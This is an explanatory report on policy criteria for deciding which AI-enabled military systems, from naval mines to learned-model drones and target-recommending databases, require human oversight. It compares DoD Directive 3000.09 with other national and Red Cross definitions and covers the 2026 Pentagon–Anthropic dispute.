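# Criteria for deciding which AI-enabled military systems require human oversight

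## What oversight of a weapon means and why it needs a criterion

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search for, recognise and rank targets and, in some weapons, to attack them. An AI-enabled military system is a weapon, or software that informs the use of weapons, that depends on AI for some of its functions. Most people agree that some of these systems need closer human oversight than a rifle or a truck does, but they disagree about which ones. An oversight criterion is the test for whether a system is subject to extra oversight. Proposed criteria include whether a weapon picks its own targets, whether it relies on machine learning, whether a person approves each strike, and what could go wrong in the place where the system operates. The United States is revising its own criterion. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon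 90 days from June 2026 to update its directive on autonomy in weapons.

Rule-makers must choose some criterion because the features that worry people are so common. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) point out in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* that modern weapons use autonomous functions throughout, from navigation to target identification, and that some of these, such as a robot planning its own path, worry almost nobody. Ukraine alone fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. No panel of senior officials could examine every software change in an inventory that large. A criterion therefore has to catch the systems that deserve scrutiny (coverage) and still be easy enough for officials to apply consistently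 (tractability).

### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the steps of an attack the kill chain. A person or a piece of software finds a possible target, identifies it and selects it from among the candidates. The strike is then approved and carried out, and the result is assessed. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several national doctrines into a cycle of four phases: setting goals, drawing up target lists and choosing the means of attack, executing the mission, and assessing the outcome. In practice the phases overlap and feed back into one another, and the decision to use force can take shape well before the strike.

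AI can be used at nearly every step. To find targets, software filters more sensor data than analysts could read and flags what they should look at. To identify them, an image-recognition model labels an object in a drone image as, say, a tank. CSIS describes such automatic target recognition as routine in Ukraine. Other software ranks possible targets or nominates new ones. When a commander is deciding whether to approve an attack, AI may estimate the likely civilian harm or suggest a munition. One American start-up has advertised a chatbot for suggesting munitions, whose training data purportedly includes military doctrine and the law of war.

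During a strike, guidance software can keep a munition on its target after the radio link drops. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area and then dives onto its target), could do this once an operator had chosen the target, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). After the strike, AI can help estimate the damage. The exception is setting overall goals, where Blanchard and Bruun judge that AI's role is still more aspiration than fact.

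Autonomous weapon systems and decision-support systems do most of this work. An autonomous weapon system operates in the execution phase and, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions in any phase, but does not itself apply force. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a combatant will attack the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same error by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. One of the main differences among the proposed criteria is how much protection they assume that person provides.

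### Operator supervision and institutional review

"This system requires human oversight" can mean operator supervision, in which a person can approve, watch or stop the system while it is in use. It can also mean institutional review, in which officials, lawyers and testers assess the system before a force develops, fields or changes it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) treats an operator's power to break off an engagement separately from senior officials' approval before fielding.

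A system can be thoroughly examined before use but unsupervised during use, or supervised during use but never tested. A drone that flies beyond radio range has no supervisor during its attack, even if many lawyers and test engineers examined it beforehand. An analyst might approve every name that a targeting database produces, although nobody has measured how often the database is wrong.

The "loop" terms describe operator supervision only. With a person *in* the loop, the system waits for approval before it attacks. With a person *on* the loop, it attacks without waiting for approval, but someone watches and can intervene. With people *out of* the loop, it attacks without approval or monitoring. These terms describe how a weapon is used, and one weapon may be used in several ways. The American Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to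 engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Just Security describes a less clear case. The defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call on each target, which would put the operator in the loop. Inspecting the drone alone would not show which description was right.

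Live supervision is sometimes unavailable. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper by Boardman and McNeish from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, lists the reasons. Enemy jamming or the weather can cut communications. An attack may arrive faster than a person can react. There may be more systems than people to watch them, or more information than anyone can take in. People then have to exercise control in advance, by limiting where, when and how the system may operate and setting the conditions under which it must abort.

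According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, people have most control over an autonomous weapon when they are deciding whether and how to build it, and least when it is in use. This is a good argument for institutional review, but whoever sets the limits in advance must foresee legal and moral complications that an operator might have recognised as they arose.

Two phrases dominate the debate about how much human involvement is enough. *Meaningful human control*, the standard favoured by humanitarian groups, requires people to keep real control over uses of force. *Appropriate levels of human judgment*, the United States standard, lets the kind and timing of human involvement vary with the system and its use. Neither has an agreed definition. According to Just Security, the American phrase is deliberately vague, and the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level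 of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. The British government borrows from both standards and opposes weapons without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle".

A NATO research team tried to make the idea of control more exact by splitting it into six dimensions, which Boardman and McNeish set out. They are:

- the user's freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
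- the user's ability to change what the system does
- the time available for doing so
- the user's understanding of the situation
- the user's understanding of the system
- the user's ability to predict how the system will behave

A person who scores badly on most of these six dimensions has what diplomats now call nominal human control. That person is there mainly to satisfy a policy and may be blamed for an outcome nobody could have changed. Each dimension is a matter of degree, but a criterion based on control has to give a yes or no answer, so somebody must still decide how much time or understanding is enough.

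### Written rules and learned models

Many worries about AI in weapons come from how modern software acquires its behaviour. An engineer who writes a rule by hand makes the condition explicit, such as "if a radar signal has this frequency and pulse pattern, steer towards it." Another engineer can read that rule, work out what it will do with any signal, and test the borderline cases.

A learned model is built differently. Engineers collect many examples, such as photographs labeled "tank" or "truck", and run a training procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's answers match the labels. The finished model consists of those numbers. It may sort photographs far better than any rule an engineer could write. But nobody wrote down how to tell a tank from a truck, and the numbers may partly reflect something else the tank photographs had in common, such as the trees behind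 the vehicles.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data that engineers used to train or test a model and the data it meets in use. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that learned from forest scenes and then misidentifies vehicles in a desert. It also describes a less obvious case, in which a model learns from many landscapes but still does badly in the tropics because its developers tested and tuned it only in temperate Europe, and so fitted it to the test site. Both examples are hypothetical and don't come from trials of fielded weapons. The underlying weakness is well documented in civilian AI, where researchers use the term brittleness to mean that performance can fall quickly after changes a person would consider irrelevant.

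*Drift after deployment* is a loss of performance over time, which can happen even if the model doesn't change. For example, the enemy may cover its vehicles with netting or introduce new types, while the model still classifies vehicles based on older images. Because the decline can be gradual, operators may not notice it. A system that passed its tests can therefore become unfit for use, and a single review before fielding would miss this.

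*Opacity* means that people cannot readily tell why a model gave a particular answer, even by inspecting the numbers inside it. Blanchard and Bruun tie opacity to a shortage of methods for establishing when and how such systems fail, and they warn that some faults become noticeable only after significant harm. Opacity also makes shift and drift harder to catch, because testers have no written rules to read and must infer how the model works from its outputs.

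Learning and autonomy are different properties, and a weapon can have either without the other. Conn and colleagues observe that an anti-personnel mine is ethically troubling even though it uses no AI, while a learned model may do no more than help a robot recognise obstacles. People who use "AI weapon" and "autonomous weapon" as synonyms will therefore disagree about cases without noticing that they are talking about different things.

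### Scope, requirements and proof

Anyone writing rules for AI-enabled military systems has to decide which systems the rules cover, what the rules require, and how developers show that their systems comply. An oversight criterion determines only which systems are covered. Fire regulations work the same way. A building's height may bring it under the regulations, which then require a certain number of exits, and an inspector checks that the exits exist. An owner's claim that the building has plenty of exits should not exempt it from inspection.

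Arguments about military AI often confuse whether a system needs review with whether it would pass. Suppose a developer claims that a targeting model needs no special review because it is 98 per cent accurate. The review is supposed to establish that accuracy, and the figure means little unless we know which data it came from. The principle of meaningful human control causes a similar confusion. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trace both calls for outright bans and calls for a person to approve every attack to this principle, so it can either define which weapons are forbidden or set a condition that permitted weapons must meet. The Department of Defense directive separates these questions more clearly by covering applicability, policy and testing in different parts, so a critic can dispute its scope without disputing its testing rules.

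Keeping the questions apart is also politically useful. States that own borderline weapons have a strong reason to press for a narrow definition if falling within the scope of a rule means a ban, but they can accept a wider one if it means an extra round of testing. Just Security cites disagreement over how to define lethal autonomous weapons as one reason for the slow progress of the United Nations talks, which have gone on for more than a decade.

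### Five test systems

Problems with definitions in this field tend to become clear only when someone applies the definitions to actual equipment. Five systems, some of them decades old, are enough to show most of the differences between the proposed criteria.

A **naval mine** is an underwater explosive charge that detonates when a ship touches it or its sensors detect a passing hull. Nobody approves the explosion, and a traditional mine contains no learned model. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note the complaint that the usual American definition of an autonomous weapon is broad enough to include naval mines. The Department of Defense avoids this problem by excluding mines from its directive.

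A ship-defence gun such as the Phalanx tracks incoming missiles by radar and shoots at them in the last seconds of their flight. The design predates modern machine learning. The crew can watch the gun and stop it in automatic mode, but Boardman and McNeish cite point defence, the close-range protection of a ship or a base, as a case where the response may have to be too fast for live supervision.

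The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition that searches for enemy radar transmitters and destroys them. It entered service in the late 1980s or early 1990s (accounts differ). Simmons-Edler and colleagues regard weapons of its generation as predictable because their tracking functions are simple. The Hoover Institution essay calls the Harpy basically autonomous but adds that its sensors cannot target people directly. An attack could still harm anyone operating the radar.

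The newest of the weapons is a **drone that recognises targets with a learned model**. Russia deployed one, the V2U, in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence described it as an autonomous loitering munition, and it can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack a target without an operator. How far it does so is unclear, because CSIS calls the V2U fully autonomous but says in the same passage that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone. Some loitering munitions can switch between attacking on their own and waiting for a person's approval, depending on the mission.

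A **database that recommends people as targets** is a decision-support system. It compares records of how people move and behave with the records of people a force already suspects, and it nominates those who resemble the suspects. Blanchard and Bruun describe such target nomination as reportedly already in use, and Israel's Lavender is the best-known reported example. An officer reads the name and decides whether to strike, and a separate weapon with no link to the software carries out the strike.

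## Autonomy in choosing and attacking targets as the criterion

The most widely used criterion requires extra oversight for any weapon that, once switched on, selects and attacks targets by itself, whatever technology it uses. The fullest version of this test is in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, calls the 2012 version the world's first policy on such weapons. The directive is internal department policy, not law, but politicians, companies and campaigners now use its terms in their arguments, and rival definitions are easiest to understand by comparison with it.

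### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. To select means to identify an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack. A weapon can therefore navigate, avoid obstacles and time its own explosion without being autonomous. Weapons with a person on the loop, which the directive calls operator-supervised, count as autonomous. The 2012 text, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, used "human operator" where the current text uses "operator". The change seems to make little difference, since the glossary defines an operator as a person.

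A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage" single targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, determine when to fire and steer the munition through its final approach, as long as the operator chooses which targets to attack.

The semi-autonomous category also includes some "fire and forget" missiles that lock on after launch. Such a missile flies to an area, turns on its seeker and homes in on what it finds there. The Pentagon treats it as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only the target the operator intended. This rule is generous, because the missile picks out an object by itself and the operator selects the target only by aiming the missile at the right patch of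 sky or sea at the right time.

An operator may select a group of targets and leave the rest to the weapon, but the directive requires the group to be discrete, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class of targets or a particular type, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. An operator who sends a munition against the column now crossing a certain bridge has selected a target, but if the operator orders it to destroy any tank of one model within 50 kilometres, the weapon selects the targets.

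### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive does not apply to mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand (by laser or wire, for example), unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, or any system that is not a weapon system. The cyber exclusion is important because a program that spreads through a network and chooses which machines to wreck does something very like selecting and engaging targets.

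Every weapon inside the directive's scope, including semi-autonomous ones, must be tested and must let people exercise appropriate levels of judgment over the use of force. Certain autonomous weapons also need a senior review, which is the extra oversight that the criterion triggers. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

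The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon can keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intends, and that it will otherwise break off or ask an operator for more input. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Horowitz describes the review as a simple checklist of rules that already bind every weapon. Research, prototyping and experiments need no review. Breaking Defense reported that this exemption excluded the most advanced American projects from review in 2023, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly with piloted ones. But "fielding" covers any operational use, so a prototype that a commander takes to war would need approval.

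Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that protect a staffed base or a crewed vehicle or ship from very fast or massed attacks, and that select only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people)
- operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, again by selecting only materiel
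- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, which would include some jammers

The 2023 revision widened these exemptions. Weapons defending a base no longer have to be at the base, and a person may supervise them over a network. Breaking Defense pointed out that if the network fails, such a weapon may still fire with nobody watching. That could save lives when an enemy jams communications before a missile attack, but it could also kill people if the system makes a mistake, as Patriot launchers did in 2003.

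The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher, told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work". Almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as protecting the drone. Kallenborn imagined a supply-carrying robot dog with an automatic cannon for self-defence. If it came near enemy tanks, it could fight them without senior approval because tanks are materiel, even though they usually have people in them.

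The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires the Pentagon to notify the U.S. Congress of waivers. An earlier act requires annual reports until 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

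### The five test systems under the directive

The naval mine fits the definition of an autonomous weapon as well as any weapon does, but the directive excludes mines by name. The exclusion must rest on something other than how mines behave, such as the separate body of law on mines or the military's wish to keep the directive manageable.

The **Phalanx gun** is also an autonomous weapon when it is in automatic mode. Horowitz writes that the Navy has deployed it since 1980 and in the past few years has used it against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. An operator normally controls the gun directly and switches to automatic when there are too many threats to handle. The gun needs no senior review because it is supervised, defends a crewed ship and shoots at materiel, all of which are necessary for the exemption. The same gun mounted on a truck and sent forward to hunt for vehicles would need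 approval.

The Harpy does not qualify for such an exemption. No operator selects the radar that it attacks. It is an offensive weapon and it destroys what it hits, so if an American service wanted to buy it, the three officials would have to approve. But approval may be unnecessary if the crew already knows where one particular radar is and launches the Harpy so that nothing else is likely to be transmitting within its reach. That use looks much like the "lock-on-after-launch" missile that the directive classes as semi-autonomous. The same munition would then count as autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on what its crew knew before launch.

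Whether a **drone that recognises targets with a learned model** needs the review also depends on how its targets are chosen, regardless of its use of machine learning. If it roams and attacks whatever it recognises as a tank, it needs the review. If an operator picks a tank on a screen and the model only keeps the drone pointed at that tank after the radio link drops, the drone is semi-autonomous and exempt. In Just Security's account, Ukraine's drones worked roughly in this second way in Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 raid on Russian airfields: operators chose the final target groups, and onboard software could adjust the flight path and detonate the explosive on impact.

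On the usual reading, the directive does not cover the database that recommends people as targets, because the database is not a weapon. The directive uses the definition of "weapon system" in the Pentagon's general dictionary, which includes the related equipment a weapon needs to be self-sufficient, so someone could argue that targeting software counts. Even then, as long as an officer chooses from the database's list, an operator has selected the target, and the weapon that carries out the strike is at most semi-autonomous.

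Of the five systems, only the Harpy and the learned drone could need the senior review, and users could employ either one in a way that does not require it.

### How often the review has taken place

In 2019, seven years after the directive was issued, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the department had not yet had to put any weapon through the senior review. Breaking Defense wrote that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had the combination of features that triggers the review, or that some did and received waivers.

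The statement alone does not establish which reading is right, but independent evidence supports a version of the first. Horowitz writes that many people inside the Pentagon believed the directive banned autonomous weapons, and Lawfare reported that some leaders treated it as a de facto bureaucratic barrier. A programme manager who believes this will keep an operator's approval in the design and never apply for a review. In that case the criterion was influencing weapon design even though it produced no reviews, so their absence is weak evidence about whether it was too narrow.

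The misunderstanding persisted in June 2026, when a defence official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive contains no such requirement, and Horowitz says its drafters left the phrase out on purpose. Even the Congressional Research Service's primer describes the senior review as applying to some semi-autonomous weapons, although the directive exempts them unless they also have an autonomous mode.

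Nobody outside the government can now check whether the count is still zero. When campaigners asked in January 2023, the Pentagon told them it could not comment on specific weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials were still refusing to comment that October. The annual reports to Congress should contain the answer, at least for lethal weapons that the Pentagon has approved or deployed.

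### Broader and narrower definitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, starts from nearly the same idea as the Pentagon. Its 2021 position defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile", such as the heat or shape of a vehicle. The Red Cross is concerned that the user does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

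The Red Cross makes no exception for mines, which it regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Its definition also has no equivalent of the Pentagon's "specific target group". A missile that flies to a tank formation and uses a target profile to choose one of the tanks would arguably be autonomous under the Red Cross definition but semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's. The two definitions could differ in the same way on many missiles already in service.

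Britain used to require much more of a system before calling it autonomous. Under its 2011 and 2017 military doctrine, an autonomous system had to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and had to choose a course of action based on that understanding. The Phalanx, which the Royal Navy uses, calculates whether a radar track is going to hit the ship, but it doesn't understand intent. The navy could therefore classify it as merely automated, as could the owner of any other weapon that existed at the time. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition differed from those of other governments, and Britain has since dropped it. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, current British policy refers to "appropriate human oversight".

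China's definition is narrow for a different reason. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks, China listed five features that a weapon must have to count as a lethal autonomous weapon: it is lethal, no human intervenes at any point in its task, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. The definition therefore excludes any weapon that a person can switch off or that can distinguish military targets from civilian ones. The laws of war already prohibit weapons that cannot be aimed at military targets, so a new rule based on this definition would ban very little that is not already illegal.

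| System | US directive | Red Cross | Britain's former definition | China's 2018 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval mine | Excluded by name | Covered | Not covered | Not covered: does not learn |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Covered, exempt from senior review | Covered | Not covered | Not covered: the crew can stop it |
| Harpy | Covered, normally needs senior review | Covered | Not covered | Not covered: does not learn |
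| Drone with a learned model | Needs senior review if it picks its own targets | Covered if it picks its own targets | Not covered | Not covered: it can tell targets apart |
| Database recommending people | Not a weapon | Not covered while a person decides | Not covered | Not covered |

The British and Chinese definitions fail as oversight criteria because they describe weapons that nobody owns. They may have had a diplomatic use, since a state can support strict rules on such weapons without giving up any of its own. The American and Red Cross definitions are much closer to each other, and differ mainly in their exceptions for mines and target groups rather than in their idea of autonomy. None of the four definitions covers the database. How to treat software that recommends targets is a question about human approval, which these definitions mostly assume.

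### The formation that scatters

Even the American wording, the most detailed of the four, is hard to apply to a fairly ordinary mission. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a "particular formation of enemy tanks" that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to look for cover, and the wording doesn't make clear whether the swarm may attack them one by one.

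At launch, the swarm seems to be semi-autonomous and to need no senior review, because a person selected a discrete group of tanks. By the time the swarm arrives, that group has dispersed. A tank driving across country at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so tanks that scatter in all directions could be anywhere in an area of about 300 square kilometres, which may also contain other tanks.

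One answer is that the operator selected those particular tanks and they remain selected wherever they go, but the drones would then have to identify them. An image-recognition model can label a vehicle as a tank, perhaps of a certain model, but it usually cannot recognize it as the one that was third in the column 20 minutes ago. In practice the swarm would attack tanks of the right type, and the directive specifically rules out a type as a target group.

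If the operator's selection instead lapsed when the formation broke up, the swarm is choosing its own targets and has become an autonomous weapon in mid-flight, without the approval such weapons need. Restricting the swarm to a set area would limit the damage, but according to Just Security, it is uncertain whether the swarm should be allowed to search for the tanks even then. All the tanks inside a given area are still a class of target. If the swarm then attacked unlawfully, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original target was responsible.

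The directive contains a partial answer. A weapon that cannot complete an attack in line with the commander's intentions must break it off or request more input. If the enemy is jamming the radio, the swarm cannot request input, so it ought to break off the attack. But this depends on what the commander intended, and a commander who wanted the tanks destroyed may well have meant the attack to go ahead even after they moved.

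The Pentagon could tighten the definition by requiring a weapon to keep the selected targets continuously in view. That would resolve the example, but it would also cover the lock-on-after-launch missiles that the directive deliberately exempts. A time limit on the selection, set in minutes according to how fast the targets move, might do less harm. Either way, officials have to classify the swarm years before the battle, but whether it is autonomous may depend on what the tank drivers do while it is in the air.

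### Autonomy as a software setting

Another objection is that a weapon's autonomy often depends on its settings, so a legal category based on autonomy may not describe the weapon very well. According to Just Security, some weapons can now operate fully autonomously but are semi-autonomous in the field "by doctrine and policy alone". The Altius drones, for example, can reportedly run a whole mission but wait for an operator's decision.

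The Turkish Kargu-2 drone shows how hard it can be to establish whether a weapon attacked autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, says that a human operator fully performs its precision strikes. A 2021 United Nations report on the war in Libya described its use against supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous, which STM disputes. Examining the wreckage might show what the drone could do, but probably not which mode it was in.

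The directive partly addresses the objection. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous for the senior review, so a service cannot avoid the review by promising to use only the semi-autonomous mode. Commanders need approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions. The Pentagon's acquisition rules must also require a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding.

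The wording still leaves a gap. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets, but semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to engage only what an operator has selected. A munition might, for example, have a dormant function for hunting any armoured vehicle in a given area, which the maker included for another customer and the American service buying the munition does not plan to turn on. This munition is autonomous by capability but semi-autonomous by intention. The exemption from senior review also depends on intention, because it asks whether the weapon has a mode in which it is intended to function autonomously. The service could plausibly skip the review, even though a single software update could turn the munition into a weapon that needed it.

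The ability to change a system's autonomy setting is a smaller problem within one military than between states. Within a military, superiors can order subordinates to leave the setting alone, keep records and punish anyone who disobeys. Armed forces already use such orders to restrict when soldiers may fire ordinary guns. States have no such authority over each other. An inspector who looks at a rival's drone cannot tell how the rival will configure it next week, so a treaty based on the setting would depend largely on trust.

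### The kill chain as the weapon

CSIS argues that the directive wrongly focuses on the autonomy of individual drones and missiles, when the software that connects many drones and sensors is doing more and more of the choosing. Ukraine's Delta system began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers. It now combines drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensors and reports from civilians, and tracks each drone's location. CSIS expects such software eventually to make the decisions from detection through to the choice of weapon. Each drone might then simply fly where the software sends it, and a review of the drone alone would miss the autonomy in the system.

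CSIS therefore wants the definition to cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is software that commands munitions. The directive's test has always been whether a human or a machine selects the target, so it should not matter which computer does it. Without the change, a military could avoid review by moving the target-selection software from the drone to a server.

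But CSIS describes the scope of its proposal inconsistently. Its formal definition keeps the condition that no human intervenes. Delta, as used today, and the database that recommends people would remain outside that definition because a commander still decides on each attack. Elsewhere CSIS writes that the directive would then cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would include the database, and possibly the program that sorts satellite images before anyone looks for targets in them. The formal definition makes a small fix to the autonomy criterion, while the broader description would replace it with a criterion based on consequences. Officials would then have to distinguish software that contributes to a strike from other software used in the same headquarters.

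### The dispute over "fully autonomous weapons"

In early 2026 the meaning of these terms began to matter in Pentagon contracts. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had won a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and Google, OpenAI and xAI had each won one too. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Anthropic refused to give up its two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

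The Pentagon and Anthropic seemed to disagree less about autonomous weapons than about who would have the final say. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the department had no interest in deploying such weapons but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not oppose them in principle. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes him as writing that they "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's leading AI models are not reliable enough to run them. Better test results could in principle remove that objection.

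Neither side's words match the directive. Parnell's statement cannot be literally true, since the Phalanx is an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's own definition and has been on American ships for more than 40 years. Parnell presumably meant something narrower. Anthropic's phrase, "fully autonomous", is not a category in the directive. The Congressional Research Service uses "full autonomy" for weapons with people out of the loop and distinguishes it from human-supervised autonomy, but the directive puts both in one category.

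Suppose one person watches 200 drones find and attack vehicles, and can stop them all with a button. In the Congressional Research Service's usage, the swarm is supervised and not fully autonomous, so Anthropic's exception would not apply. Under the directive's main definition, the swarm is an autonomous weapon, so a reader might expect the exception to cover it. Claude would also more likely be helping to plan the mission than steering the drones. The Pentagon is not publicly known to have used Claude inside an autonomous weapon, but NOTUS writes that the model reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran. An exception for fully autonomous weapons does not obviously cover that kind of work.

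The phrase "all lawful purposes" did little to reassure Anthropic, because a company that accepted those terms would be relying on a directive that prohibits no type of weapon and that its customer, the Pentagon, can rewrite.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C. The California court temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the Pentagon's label. The Congressional Research Service interpreted the Washington ruling as undoing the California order, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the wider government ban remained blocked. Two of the three appeal judges sounded sceptical of Anthropic's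 case at a hearing on 19 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

Anthropic did better in late August, when a judge blocked the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Axios expected the government to appeal, and the Washington case, which concerns a separate designation under a different statute, was still open. Because these cases are about what the government may do to a supplier, they are unlikely to produce a definition of a fully autonomous weapon.

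### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House memorandum NSPM-11, of 5 June 2026, required the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year after that. The memorandum specifies almost nothing about what should change. It calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but does not mention the definition of autonomy, the exemptions or the senior review.

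A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update, asking what would protect servicemembers and allies if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment (Gallego 2026). In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Horowitz wrote that an update was already on the way and made sense given the pace of the technology, but that what mattered was its contents. Just Security wanted clearer limits on target groups, and CSIS wanted the update to use its new definition.

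Congress considered writing parts of the policy into law. A defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would codify the 2023 review process, Liang reports. It would also specify what human judgment requires, including operator supervision, a way to stop the weapon, and records of how it selected its targets. The House committee's version would leave more to the Pentagon, requiring it only to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind. In the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate's provisions would survive.

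Searches up to early December 2026 found no public text of a revised directive and no report that the Pentagon had issued one. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a revision without publishing it. The law requires the secretary to tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, so some members of Congress may know more than the public does. The 2023 text is the latest public version.

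The Pentagon has meanwhile kept moving towards wider use of these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo that calls for the command to start operating by 1 October 2027. By then its staff will need to know whether a swarm has to turn back if it loses sight of its target group.

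## Dependence on machine learning as the criterion

Directive 3000.09 treats two drones alike if both pick their own targets, even if one follows rules an engineer wrote and the other relies on a model trained on photographs. In a May 2025 paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that this difference should help decide which systems get extra oversight. Most of the five authors work at Harvard, and one is at the U.S. Army War College.

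They propose enhanced oversight for any system that meets two conditions:

- The learning condition: the system needs machine-learning methods, such as neural networks, in order to function, and these methods bring AI-specific risks. The paper's examples are misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably, drifting after deployment, and performing worse in environments unlike the training data.
- The lethal-force condition: at least one capability that requires machine learning contributes to decisions about lethal force, or advises on them, with some degree of autonomy. Human oversight makes no difference.

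Because the test is whether a system depends on machine learning, the result is the same whether or not an operator chooses the targets. Under Pentagon policy, by contrast, a weapon is usually exempt from senior review if an operator chooses its targets. The paper also makes proposals about nuclear weapons, AI that commands soldiers, and international standards, but the test does not depend on them.

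### Applying the test to the five systems

| System | Needs machine learning to function? | Learned part contributes to lethal force? | Enhanced oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval mine | No | Has no learned part | No |
| Phalanx | No | Has no learned part | No |
| Harpy | No | Has no learned part | No |
| Drone with a learned model | Yes | Yes | Yes, even if an operator picks the target |
| Database recommending people | Yes, if a learned model does the matching | Yes, by advising | Yes |

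The answers for the older weapons hold only for their traditional designs. A mine that used a learned model to tell warships from ferries by their sound would meet both conditions.

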